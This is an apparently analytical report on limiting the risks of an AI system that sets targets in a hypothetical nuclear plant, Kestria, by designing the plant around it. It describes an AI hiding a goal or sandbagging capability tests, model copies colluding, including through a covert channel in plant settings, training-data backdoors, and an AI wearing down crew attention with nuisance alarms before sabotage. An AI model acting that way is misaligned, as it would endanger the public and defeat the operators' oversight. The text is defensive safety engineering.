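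A second copy of a language model can catch a mistake that the first made by chance, because the model's output usually involves some randomness. Copies with different instructions or information may also respond differently, but the operator cannot assume that they will, especially when an attacker has found an input that misleads the model.

Buying the second model from another company helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On questions with four choices, chance alone would make them agree a third of the time. If c were also 0.6 for dangerous flaws, both models would have the flaw about once in 1,700 cases instead of once in a million. Nobody has measured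 c for dangerous flaws, and exam mistakes may be a poor guide to it.

People who collude have to talk to each other, and anyone they approach may report them. Copies of a model may be able to collude without communicating, because they tend to respond to the same signal in the same way. They can also communicate if they find a channel. *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* (Tidy, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents did so.

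The three regulators also warn of a common-cause failure if several sites use the same AI system. The American industry has good reason to share one, because a single plant could hardly afford to develop its own. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that the organisations behind NIVA chose one supplier for it through a competition. The risk is modest when a shared model is used for document searches, but one that set targets would create the same gap in the DBT as a flaw in a shared controller.

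### Vetting and watching software

A new model has no criminal record, debts or former employers for an operator to check. The nearest substitutes are its training data, its test results and the security of the company that built it. Few nuclear operators could examine any of these properly, and a supplier may treat the training data as a trade secret.

Training data deserves suspicion because outsiders write most of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) showed that about 250 planted documents gave a model a hidden trigger, and that larger models with far more training data needed no more. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than sabotaging a reactor. Still, planting documents might help an outsider much as taking a job at the plant does, and it would take less effort.

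Researchers have begun to study whether a model has an aim its users don't know about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded could inspect the model's inner workings and training data. The fourth, which failed, could only send the model questions and read its answers. This is progress, and it goes further than anything a personnel officer can do with a human mind. But the teams knew they were looking for something, and the researchers knew it was there. An authority would need to know how often such an audit misses a hidden aim in a model nobody has tampered with, and no established figure exists. An operator who rents access to a model would also be limited to asking it questions, like the team that failed.

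Continuous observation works better than vetting for an AI system. An operator can record every measurement the system reads and every target it sends, then replay the situation with a copy of the system, which can't be done with a technician. The weak point is the people who watch it. At one decision a minute, the crew would see 525,600 a year, nearly all of them sensible. The three regulators expect that people may stop checking a system that usually works, and then no longer serve as a backup. Bye adds that operators who only monitor may lose the skill to take over.

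Managers can look for signs of resentment in an employee, but nobody knows of equivalent signs in an AI system. The crew also cannot assume that the system will stop once they notice what it is doing, as a non-violent human insider might. They have to disconnect it, which is at least easier than disarming a guard.

### Whether tests can supply the missing limit

If nobody can infer the system's skill from its background, testers could measure it with a capability evaluation, in which they give the system a task and see whether it succeeds. Kestria's operator could connect the model to a plant simulator, instruct it to cause damage using its two targets, and count the successes.

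Suppose the model fails in all 300 trials. If the trials are independent and its true success rate is s, the chance of that result is (1 − s)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when s is just under 1 percent. The testers can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is below about 1 percent. The American public cannot get a numerical limit like this for any attacker in the US DBT.

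One percent is a high rate for a system that may have many opportunities. A model with a true success rate of half a percent would have a 22 percent chance of failing all 300 trials and a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 later attempts. The testers would need about three million trials without a success to bring the limit down to one in a million. The number of trials is the easiest of the problems to solve, since a thousand simulators working on one-hour trials would finish in about four months.

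Generalizing across tasks is harder. If the 300 trials consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times each, they provide little evidence about an eleventh task. If each task counts as one piece of evidence, ten failures out of ten show only that the model would fail at least 74 percent of similar tasks. The trials also cover only the tasks someone thought of, so a tester who never imagines a misleading message to the crew will not include one.

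The result also depends on how the testers set up the model. More computing improved the results in the AI Security Institute's tests, and better instructions, extra software tools or further training may help as well. A failure therefore shows only what the model did under the conditions tested.

Finally, the model may not make its best attempt. Let t be the chance that it does so in a given trial. If it never succeeds otherwise, the chance of no successes in n trials is

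(1 − s × t)ⁿ.

The test limits the product s × t, not s alone. If the model makes a full attempt one time in ten, 300 failures show only that s is below about 10 percent. If t is zero, they put no limit on s. Either an honest model that refuses harmful requests or a hostile one that recognised the test would produce this result.

A tester who is allowed to retrain the model can often raise t, at least for models that researchers have locked with a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform badly unless the request contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password. For the invented system, good examples would be demonstrations of how to sabotage the plant, which the operator may not have and should hesitate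 to produce.

A mock attack also tests a plant only up to a limit, but evaluators can read that limit in the DBT. A model's failure in an evaluation does not establish the attacker's limit, because the test measures only a minimum for the model's capability, and the specification must state a maximum.

### Arguments from inability

AI developers have faced the same difficulty in deciding whether to release their own models. Some have borrowed the safety case from nuclear engineering and other hazardous industries. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the measures around it would prevent one, that it could cause one but can be trusted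 not to, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

An argument from inability is attractive because if the system cannot do the harm in any realistic setting, nobody has to know what it is aiming at. The argument corresponds to a limit on the attacker's capability in a DBT, except that the evidence comes from tests instead of intelligence reports.

*Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyber attacks. The developer lists the ways a model could cause serious harm and chooses simpler tasks to stand in for each. It then specifies how to test the model on those tasks and argues from poor results that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Each step can fail separately. For instance, the list may be incomplete, or the model may fail a simpler task for a reason that would not stop a real attack.

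This argument largely no longer works for the strongest general-purpose models. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, it explained that it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that its new model would significantly help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not shown that the model was dangerous. In cyber security, a test has since shown that Claude Mythos Preview can attack computers, so a developer cannot argue that a model like it is unable to do so.

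The argument still works for some systems. A narrow controller with 20 inputs and one output cannot plan a burglary, and establishing this does not require 300 trials. The argument may also work for a small language model that fails even the easiest tasks. An operator could deliberately choose a weaker model, giving up some performance for a stronger argument. That would be sensible for feedwater, which conventional controllers have handled for decades. It becomes less attractive as the operator needs the system to do more, because operators buy a general-purpose model for its ability to deal with unforeseen events, and that ability makes its limits hard to state.

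### Model releases and review cycles

Even a good estimate of a model's abilities applies only to that model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, or roughly one every three months. At that rate, four new models would come out between the NRC's annual threat reviews, and four to six between reviews held every 12 to 18 months, as the IAEA suggests. Twelve would come out between inspections of a plant's cyber security, which take place every three years.

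Licensing takes even longer. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, reports that licensing NuScale's small reactor took seven years and cost $500 million. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) reported that an executive order now gives the NRC 18 months to reach final decisions on applications for new reactors. Even on that schedule, an AI model named in the application would be about six releases old when the NRC decided. Dave proposes speeding up reviews further by using AI to handle the exchange of information between applicants and the agency.

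A model's test results can be badly misleading even about the next release. If an authority had written "rarely succeeds" into its specification after the Firefox tests of Mythos Preview's predecessor, that description would have been accurate for only a few months, until Mythos Preview.

However, the operator does not have to install each new release. It can freeze the model and keep the same file for years, as it would keep a certified pump. This is a strong reply because a frozen model does not change, whereas a DBT has to be revised as attackers acquire new weapons, which the operator cannot control. The operator could spend two years testing the model and the results would still apply to the system on site. Plants are used to running equipment that the rest of industry replaced long ago.

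Freezing has to cover the whole system, including the model file. If the operator connects the same model to a new database, gives it more computing time or lets it keep notes from one day to the next, the system can do things that the tested one could not. The operator cannot freeze a model that runs on the supplier's computers. The plant also changes around the model as pumps wear and engineers replace sensors, and the three regulators warn that a system's performance declines when its data no longer resemble the training data. Retraining corrects this but produces a new model that the earlier tests did not cover.

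If the model is frozen, outside attackers can also study the same version for years, using newer AI, to find an input that misleads it. The model, which the specification treats as an insider, would not improve during that time, but the cyber attackers who might exploit it would.

### What skill cannot change

However capable the system in Kestria is, it can change only two numbers, and physics determines how the plant responds. Suppose that a steam generator, the vessel in which feedwater boils, turns 500 kilograms of water a second into steam at full power, and that the trip shuts the reactor down once the vessel has lost 15 tonnes. If the system sets feedwater 10 percent too low, the vessel loses 50 kilograms a second and the trip comes after 300 seconds. If the system stops the feedwater completely, the trip comes after 30 seconds. These times are the same whether the program is brilliant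 or faulty, and it cannot cancel the trip because it has no connection to it.

Tripping the reactor can still be harmful, because each trip relies on the shutdown equipment working. If the equipment fails once in 100,000 demands, a plant with one trip a year can expect a failure every 100,000 years, and a plant with ten trips a year can expect one every 10,000. The three regulators describe a milder case, in which an AI system cuts back turbine maintenance, causing more trips and placing undue demand on the safety systems. A crew would probably disconnect a system that caused ten trips a year if they recognised it as the cause. Skill still matters in choosing when to cause a trip, for instance while the pumps that should cool the reactor afterwards are under repair.

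Engineers can also rely on the wiring only as far as they have inspected it. Bye asks when engineers can call a system confined, and whether hidden links might connect parts of the plant they believe are separate. At Purdue, the commands passed between computers in Idaho, a commercial cloud service in Virginia and a reactor in Indiana. An inspector would have had to examine all three to list everything that could reach that control rod.

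## Limiting access and consequences instead of the attacker

Kestria's authority could not complete the form for its AI system because nobody can specify the limit of the system's abilities. The authority can still work out the worst outcome the system could cause at the plant, and the operator can then change the plant until that outcome is tolerable. Engineers already use this approach against ordinary cyber attacks.

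### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE) for power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure. It starts by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes an attacker who already has every password, understands the equipment, and can get whatever tools and engineering advice the attack requires. Analysts concentrate on how bad an attack would be and largely ignore whether anyone intends one.

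The method has four phases. A team of engineers and security specialists first lists the events that would cripple the organisation, drops those that nobody could cause by computer, and ranks the rest. It then maps the equipment, suppliers and procedures involved in the worst events, looking for "unverified trust", such as a controller that accepts commands from any laptop plugged into it. Next, the team plans the attacks in detail, including which documents attackers would need and where they could get them. Finally, it looks for changes that make each event impossible to cause by computer.

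For example, suppose a computer controls the pump that fills a tank, and an overflow would be a disaster. The operator can install a separate float switch that physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. An attacker with complete control of the computer still can't make the tank overflow, however good a programmer they are.

Freeman and colleagues call a change like this a protection. If a protection is impossible or undesirable, the team uses mitigations, which help staff detect the attack, contain it or recover from it. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a Ukrainian power company that found intruders in its office network months before the blackouts of December 2015. The company couldn't remove the intruders, but it may have escaped the attack because it had caused them trouble. That explanation is only a guess about the attackers' reasons and is harder to check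 than a float switch, which anyone can test.

The float switch protects against an attack by computer alone, so the operator no longer has to assume anything about the attacker's programming skill. The operator does still have to assume that the attacker has no accomplice at the tank, because a person standing there could jam the switch.

The ranking can also place deaths below equipment damage. In the published example, the team scores each event from 0 to 5 on six criteria and multiplies each score by a weight from 1 to 3. A turbine that lost its lubricating oil, costing $42 million in repairs and lost income, gets 38 of a possible 70 points, or 54 percent. An event that killed several people but had no other effect would get 5 × 2 = 10 points, or 14 percent. The example is for electricity companies, which can change the weights, but giving safety the highest weight would raise the score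 for the deaths only to 20 percent. A nuclear operator should therefore treat any serious release of radiation as unacceptable instead of adding it to the weighted score.

An incomplete list is a more basic problem, since the team protects the plant only against the outcomes it thought of. The list may also leave out systems the organisation doesn't control, such as the water supply, which a reactor may need for cooling.

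When the team cannot afford every change, it has to consider the attacker's capability again. It decides which changes to make first by considering whether attackers have used a technique before and how difficult it would be. Freeman and colleagues leave the final decision to the organisation's managers, who may accept a risk. A power company's managers can reasonably accept a risk to their own turbine, but they have less right to accept the risk of a radioactive release that would harm other people, which is why nuclear plants have a regulator.

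### The dose limit proposed in 2026

American operators must currently prevent attackers from seriously damaging the reactor core or sabotaging spent fuel. The NRC's June 2026 proposal, which is not final, would instead require them to prevent any release that would cause radiation doses outside the plant above certain limits. The NRC already uses these limits to judge whether a site is suitable for a reactor. The limit is 25 rem for a person who spends two hours at the edge of the zone the operator controls, or who stays at the edge of a larger surrounding zone until the radioactive cloud has passed.

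The change makes technical sense because a dose limit applies to any reactor design, including new ones without a conventional core, such as those with fuel dissolved in molten salt. The NRC expects existing plants to comply by continuing to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage.

But the new objective is weaker if a plant makes full use of it. When guards must prevent core damage, the containment building around the reactor is a backup if they fail. Under a dose limit, the operator can rely on the building to meet the limit. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the NRC has estimated that the highest dose outside the plant was below 0.1 rem. If an attack had the same result, the plant would miss the present objective but meet the new one.

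These figures also support Edwin Lyman's complaint that the rule would allow a release worse than Three Mile Island's, since the rule's 25 rem is 250 times the accident's 0.1 rem. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement, he called this "the height of irresponsibility".

The proposal also introduces the "achievable target set". A target set is achievable if it meets three conditions:

- The attackers in the DBT are able to disable it.
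- Once the attackers can no longer interfere, nobody can limit the damage in time.
- Its loss would irreversibly lead to a dose above the limit.

An operator that chose the new objective would analyse its site, and the result would determine which security rules applied.

| What the analysis shows | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| No achievable target sets, even without guards, alarms or action by the crew | Nothing more under the main physical protection rule |
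| No achievable target sets, but only because of some of these measures | Follow the parts of the rule that apply, and make sure those measures will work when needed |
| At least one achievable target set | Follow the whole rule |

A plant in the first row would still have to follow the separate rules on cyber security, drug testing, staff screening and confidential information, where they apply.

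This looks like a test of the plant alone, but "achievable" means achievable by the attackers in the DBT. Let T(A) be the collection of achievable target sets when the specified attackers are A. A plant qualifies for the exemption if

T(A) = ∅, without counting any active measures.

T(A′) may still be non-empty for a stronger set of attackers A′, so the new test still depends on the old limit on the attacker.

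Setting the DBT's limit too low could also do more harm at a plant exempt from having guards. Suppose a small reactor sits under a concrete slab that 60 kilograms of explosive would break. If the DBT specifies 20 kilograms, the plant may need no guards, and attackers who bring 70 kilograms can break the slab unopposed. At an ordinary plant, the same attackers would have to fight a guard force, which might still win.

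The test is especially hard to apply to cyber attacks. To show that the attackers in the DBT could not disable a valve by computer, an analyst has to know what those attackers can do, and the public text does not specify this. The designer can avoid the question by building a valve that no computer can move.

Supporters think the flexibility is worth having. In summarising the comment from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, McGuire wrote that the framework deals with security responsibly without unnecessarily limiting nuclear technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) likewise presents the rules as a way to focus on credible risks and support new designs.

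The supporters have a strong case for some reactors. If a reactor can keep itself cool for days without pumps or electricity, that protection doesn't depend on whether a guard is asleep or has taken a bribe. Requiring a large guard force at such a plant could cost a lot and prevent very little harm.

The safety of the exemption depends on how much margin the plant has beyond the DBT, but a slab that resists 21 kilograms passes the same test as one that resists 500. The NRC could ask each applicant to calculate the weakest attacker who would make a target set achievable, and grant the exemption only if that attacker was far stronger than the DBT. Someone would still have to decide how large the margin should be, but a wrong estimate of A would matter much less.

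### Limits on what the system can reach

A dose limit applies to the whole plant. The operator can also limit which equipment a program in the plant's control system can move, and how far and how fast it can move it.

In Kestria, the AI system sends targets for reactor power and feedwater once a minute. If it stopped the feedwater completely, the reactor would trip after 30 seconds. Suppose the operator installs a limiter, a small separate device that checks each target before passing it on. It rejects any feedwater target that differs by more than a fraction f from the amount of water leaving the vessel as steam. If the vessel can lose a mass M before the trip, and W is the steam flow, the shortest time the system needs to cause a trip is

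t = M / (f × W).

With M at 15,000 kilograms, W at 500 kilograms a second and f at 5 percent, t is 600 seconds. The crew now has ten minutes to notice the falling water level and disconnect the system, and that time does not depend on how clever the system is. The limiter can cap the power target and its rate of change in the same way.

A limiter also blocks good decisions. In a rare event, the best response might be to halve the feedwater at once, and the AI might be the first to recognise this. The operator would have to leave that response to the conventional controllers and the crew. A smaller f makes the plant safer from the AI but gives the operator less reason to use it.

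Even small changes can do harm at the wrong moment, such as when a backup pump is under repair. The operator can fit a switch that disconnects the AI during such maintenance and after every trip. If engineers may reconnect it after a trip only once a year, the AI can cause at most two trips a year. With one ordinary trip added, the shutdown equipment in the earlier example would face three trips a year and fail about once in 33,000 years, compared with once in 10,000 years at ten trips a year.

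The operator also has to know what the system can reach. An inspector can list every device that receives data from the AI's computer, then every device that receives data from those, and so on until the list stops growing. The inspector should assume that an attacker can take over everything on the list. The list excludes hardwired backups and anything that only sends data to the AI through a one-way link.

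The inspector's list can miss channels that don't use a cable, such as the AI's messages to the crew, who can move equipment that the AI can't. The operator can reduce this risk by replacing the free-form sentence with a choice of 16 fixed messages, none of which tells anyone to ignore a sensor. The AI could still choose the wrong message, but it couldn't write its own argument to persuade the crew.

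Copies of the AI could also communicate through the plant itself, even if their networks were separated. If the limiter allows 11 settings for each of the two targets, there are 121 combinations, which can carry log₂ 121, or about 6.9 bits, a minute. Another copy that read the plant's flow and power measurements could receive at most about 10,000 bits a day, enough for roughly 1,200 characters of text. Noise in the measurements would reduce that amount.

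Access limits most often fail because somebody changes the plant. For example, a supplier might add a connection for remote diagnosis, or a technician might bypass the limiter to test a pump and forget to restore it. The ten-minute calculation would still look correct on paper after either change.

### Proofs about software

The limiter will probably contain software, so a malicious AI might send it a malformed number that makes it crash or lets the AI take it over. Testers can try a million inputs without finding one that does this, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input.

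Such proofs used to take too much expert labor for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with a company called Theorem on the project, which took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

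In *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), each library already had at least one fuzz test, a short program that feeds the library random data to see whether it crashes. The researchers' software compiled the library and the test into a single program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes. It then generated the claim that this program never crashes. Claude wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a separate program called Rocq checked it. If Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the claim for the repaired version. The researchers penalised repairs so that Claude would not simply rewrite a program until it could not crash.

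The claim is valuable for security because it covers every input below 64 megabytes. An attacker who can only choose the input gains nothing by being more intelligent, because the proof already covers whatever they might send, which is a guarantee a DBT can't offer.

But the proof relies on three other things. The claim has to express what the user wants. The mathematical model of the processor and operating system has to match the real ones, and here it covers only programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor. The model does not cover an attacker who makes the processor miscalculate by disturbing its power supply. Finally, the proof checker and the computer it runs on have to work correctly.

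Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that these trusted parts are large and hard for people to check. He wants engineers to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say instead which properties they have proved. The advice fits this project well because a program can be wrong in many ways without crashing.

Lim and colleagues show how a correct proof can miss even a bug of the type it is meant to exclude. Their invented library reads a file in pieces. If the file is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second request should return the remaining 24, but the library copies 40, including 16 bytes beyond the end of the file. The claim that the fuzz test never crashes is true because the test reads only once, but any ordinary program that reads twice runs into the bug.

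They propose replacing the fuzz tests with programs that can make any permitted sequence of requests, and have published such programs for 29 libraries. Claims about these programs are harder to prove because the proof must cover sequences of any length. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree that the difficult step is now deciding what to prove. Their company sells verification services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the file example supports it.

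Kestria's limiter could have a similar flaw. Suppose engineers prove that it never lets the feedwater target change by more than one percentage point a minute. The AI could still cut the target from 100 percent to 50 percent in 50 minutes. The engineers also need to prove that the limiter enforces the limit on the total difference between the target and the steam flow. A proof that it never crashes would not help, because the limiter could pass on a dangerous target without crashing.

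The engineers would struggle to prove a useful claim about the AI itself, because "never sends a harmful target" is not a mathematical statement until somebody has defined harm for every condition the plant could be in. The claim that the limiter never passes on a target more than 5 percent from the steam flow is already mathematical, and the limiter is small enough for people to read and understand the claim.

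### How other fields limit strong adversaries

Cryptographers usually assume that attackers know exactly how a code works and can intercept every encrypted message. They also assume that the attackers' computing power is limited and that the key stays secret. An attacker who can try 10¹⁸ keys a second would get through all 2⁵⁶ keys of the old DES standard in less than a tenth of a second, but would need about ten trillion years for a modern code with 2¹²⁸ keys.

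Cryptography also assumes a bounded attacker, but with a far larger safety margin than any nuclear plant can afford. Adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender, whereas an extra guard is expensive and does not double the number of attackers a plant can defeat.

The margin applies only to attackers who try every key. Most codes in use depend on nobody having found a much faster method, and a system that is good at mathematics might find one. The one-time pad is secure even against unlimited computing power, but it requires a random key as long as the message, which the two parties must deliver secretly and never reuse. Its security therefore depends on limiting the attacker's access to the key, however capable the attacker is.

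Byzantine fault tolerance is a way of designing a group of computers to agree even if some of them are corrupt. Corrupt computers may lie, cooperate with each other and tell different computers different things. The designer puts no limit on their cunning, only on their number. In the classic result, n computers can tolerate f corrupt ones only if

n > 3f.

The limit of a third comes from two requirements. The group must be able to decide after hearing from n − f computers, because the f corrupt ones might never reply. The honest answers must also outnumber the lies. The silent computers might be honest but have slow connections, in which case f of the answers received could be lies, so n − 2f must be greater than f. Unforgeable digital signatures allow more corrupt computers in some versions of the problem, but using them means relying on cryptography's limit as well.

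Counting corrupt computers is useful only if they don't all become corrupt for the same reason. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* (Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues, 2004) recommends at least four independently written versions of the software, assigned to the computers at random. Each version then runs on about a quarter of the computers, so a flaw in one version affects fewer than the limit of a third. Four copies of one AI model would count as a single version, and if two of four models from different companies shared a flaw, half the group would be corrupt.

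Rosenthal and colleagues were designing a network of libraries that preserve academic journals. They found no existing description of the attackers it would face, so they wrote their own, much like a DBT for the internet. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and false identities, and all its parts cooperate instantly. It can also eavesdrop, exploit flaws that many computers share, and discover secrets. They warned particularly against relying on passwords, citing a survey in which most commuters at a London station were reportedly willing to reveal theirs for a ballpoint pen.

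They refused to rely on any practical difficulty they noticed for the attacker, such as competition from other criminals for the same hijacked computers. A DBT author usually does rely on such difficulties, treating the difficulty of recruiting and arming people as a reason to specify fewer attackers.

Even this "unlimited" adversary has numerical limits. It can use a million computers for 100 hours or 100,000 for 100 days, and it can eavesdrop on a tenth of the computers in the network. Rosenthal and colleagues extrapolated these figures from the internet worms of the early 2000s. The figures have become dated, as those in a DBT do, but the design conclusion has held up better. The team thought nobody could afford to test a system against such attacks or expect it to survive them unharmed, so they aimed for a system that fails slowly enough for people to intervene.

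Kestria's limiter does the same when it stretches 30 seconds to ten minutes, but the extra time helps only if people use it. Rosenthal and colleagues also describe a "nuisance" attacker who sets off alarms until the staff ignore them or turn them off. An AI system could do this to Kestria's crew by causing small, harmless disturbances over several months, then use its ten minutes when nobody was paying attention.

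### What Kestria still has to assume

Suppose Kestria's operator adopts the limiter, the fixed messages and the disconnection switch. It wants to show that if a list of assumptions H₁ to Hₖ is true, then

dose(u) ≤ L, for every sequence of outputs u.

Here u is everything the AI sends over its years of service, and L is the dose limit. Unlike the DBT's requirement, this one has no set A for the AI system, so the authority can leave the entries on the system's skill, planning and aims blank. The argument now depends on the assumptions, and an assessor has to check each one.

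| Assumption | How an assessor would check it |
|---|---|
| The operator has listed every way the AI's outputs could lead to a release | Have a second team make its own list without seeing the first, and compare them |
| The vessel loses water no faster than calculated | Measure the flows during commissioning and after each change of equipment |
| The limiter keeps both targets within their limits | Read the claim, rerun the proof checker, and confirm that the installed program is the one in the proof |
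| The limiter's hardware behaves as the proof's model predicts | Test the actual device, including with a faulty power supply |
| The limiter's steam-flow sensor is accurate, and the AI can't alter it | Trace its wiring and compare it with a second sensor of a different make |
| The AI can reach nothing else | Trace every cable, wireless device and user account, and repeat this after each change |
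| The trip works and is separate from the AI | Test it regularly with the AI connected, and inspect the wiring |
| Staff disconnect the AI during risky maintenance and after trips | Compare the switch's log with the maintenance and trip records |
| No fixed message leads the crew to do something dangerous | Run simulator drills in which the messages are wrong at the worst moments |
| Nobody bypasses the limiter or the trip for the AI | Check locks, seals and staff access, and require two people for any work on either device |
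| Outside attackers don't destroy the limiter or the trip | Evaluate the guards and barriers against the DBT |

The crew's ten minutes are not on the list because the trip should shut the reactor down even if nobody notices the falling water. If the operator also wants to count the crew's response as a safeguard, the assessor can test it with unannounced drills. If the crew succeeds in all 59 of 59 drills, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 5 percent of the time under those conditions.

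An assessor can check most of the physical assumptions about as well as they can check other safety equipment. The assumption that the list of outcomes is complete is much harder to check. If two teams independently produce the same list, that is some evidence that it is complete, but engineers with similar training may overlook the same outcome. Looking for missing outcomes is a good use for a different AI system, since people can check any outcome it finds and a useless suggestion wastes only their time.

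The assumptions about people still depend on the attacker's capability. A persuasive system might achieve more with 16 fixed messages than the drills show, particularly if it has spent years watching how the crew reacts. The assumption that nobody bypasses the limiter requires a description of the insiders who might try. The last assumption depends on the armed group specified in the DBT.

The number of assumptions matters too. If each of the eleven has at most a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 11 percent. Not every false assumption would lead to a release, because the trip would still protect the reactor if only the limiter failed. But a single mistake could make more than one assumption false. For example, a contractor who carelessly rewired the instrument cabinet could both connect the AI to the trip and feed the limiter a false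 steam flow.

The assessor therefore has to repeat the checks whenever the plant changes, and the operator has to report even changes that seem unrelated to the AI. For example, if the supplier replaces a flow meter with one that accepts software updates over the network, the new meter may work perfectly and still give the AI access to the limiter's sensor.
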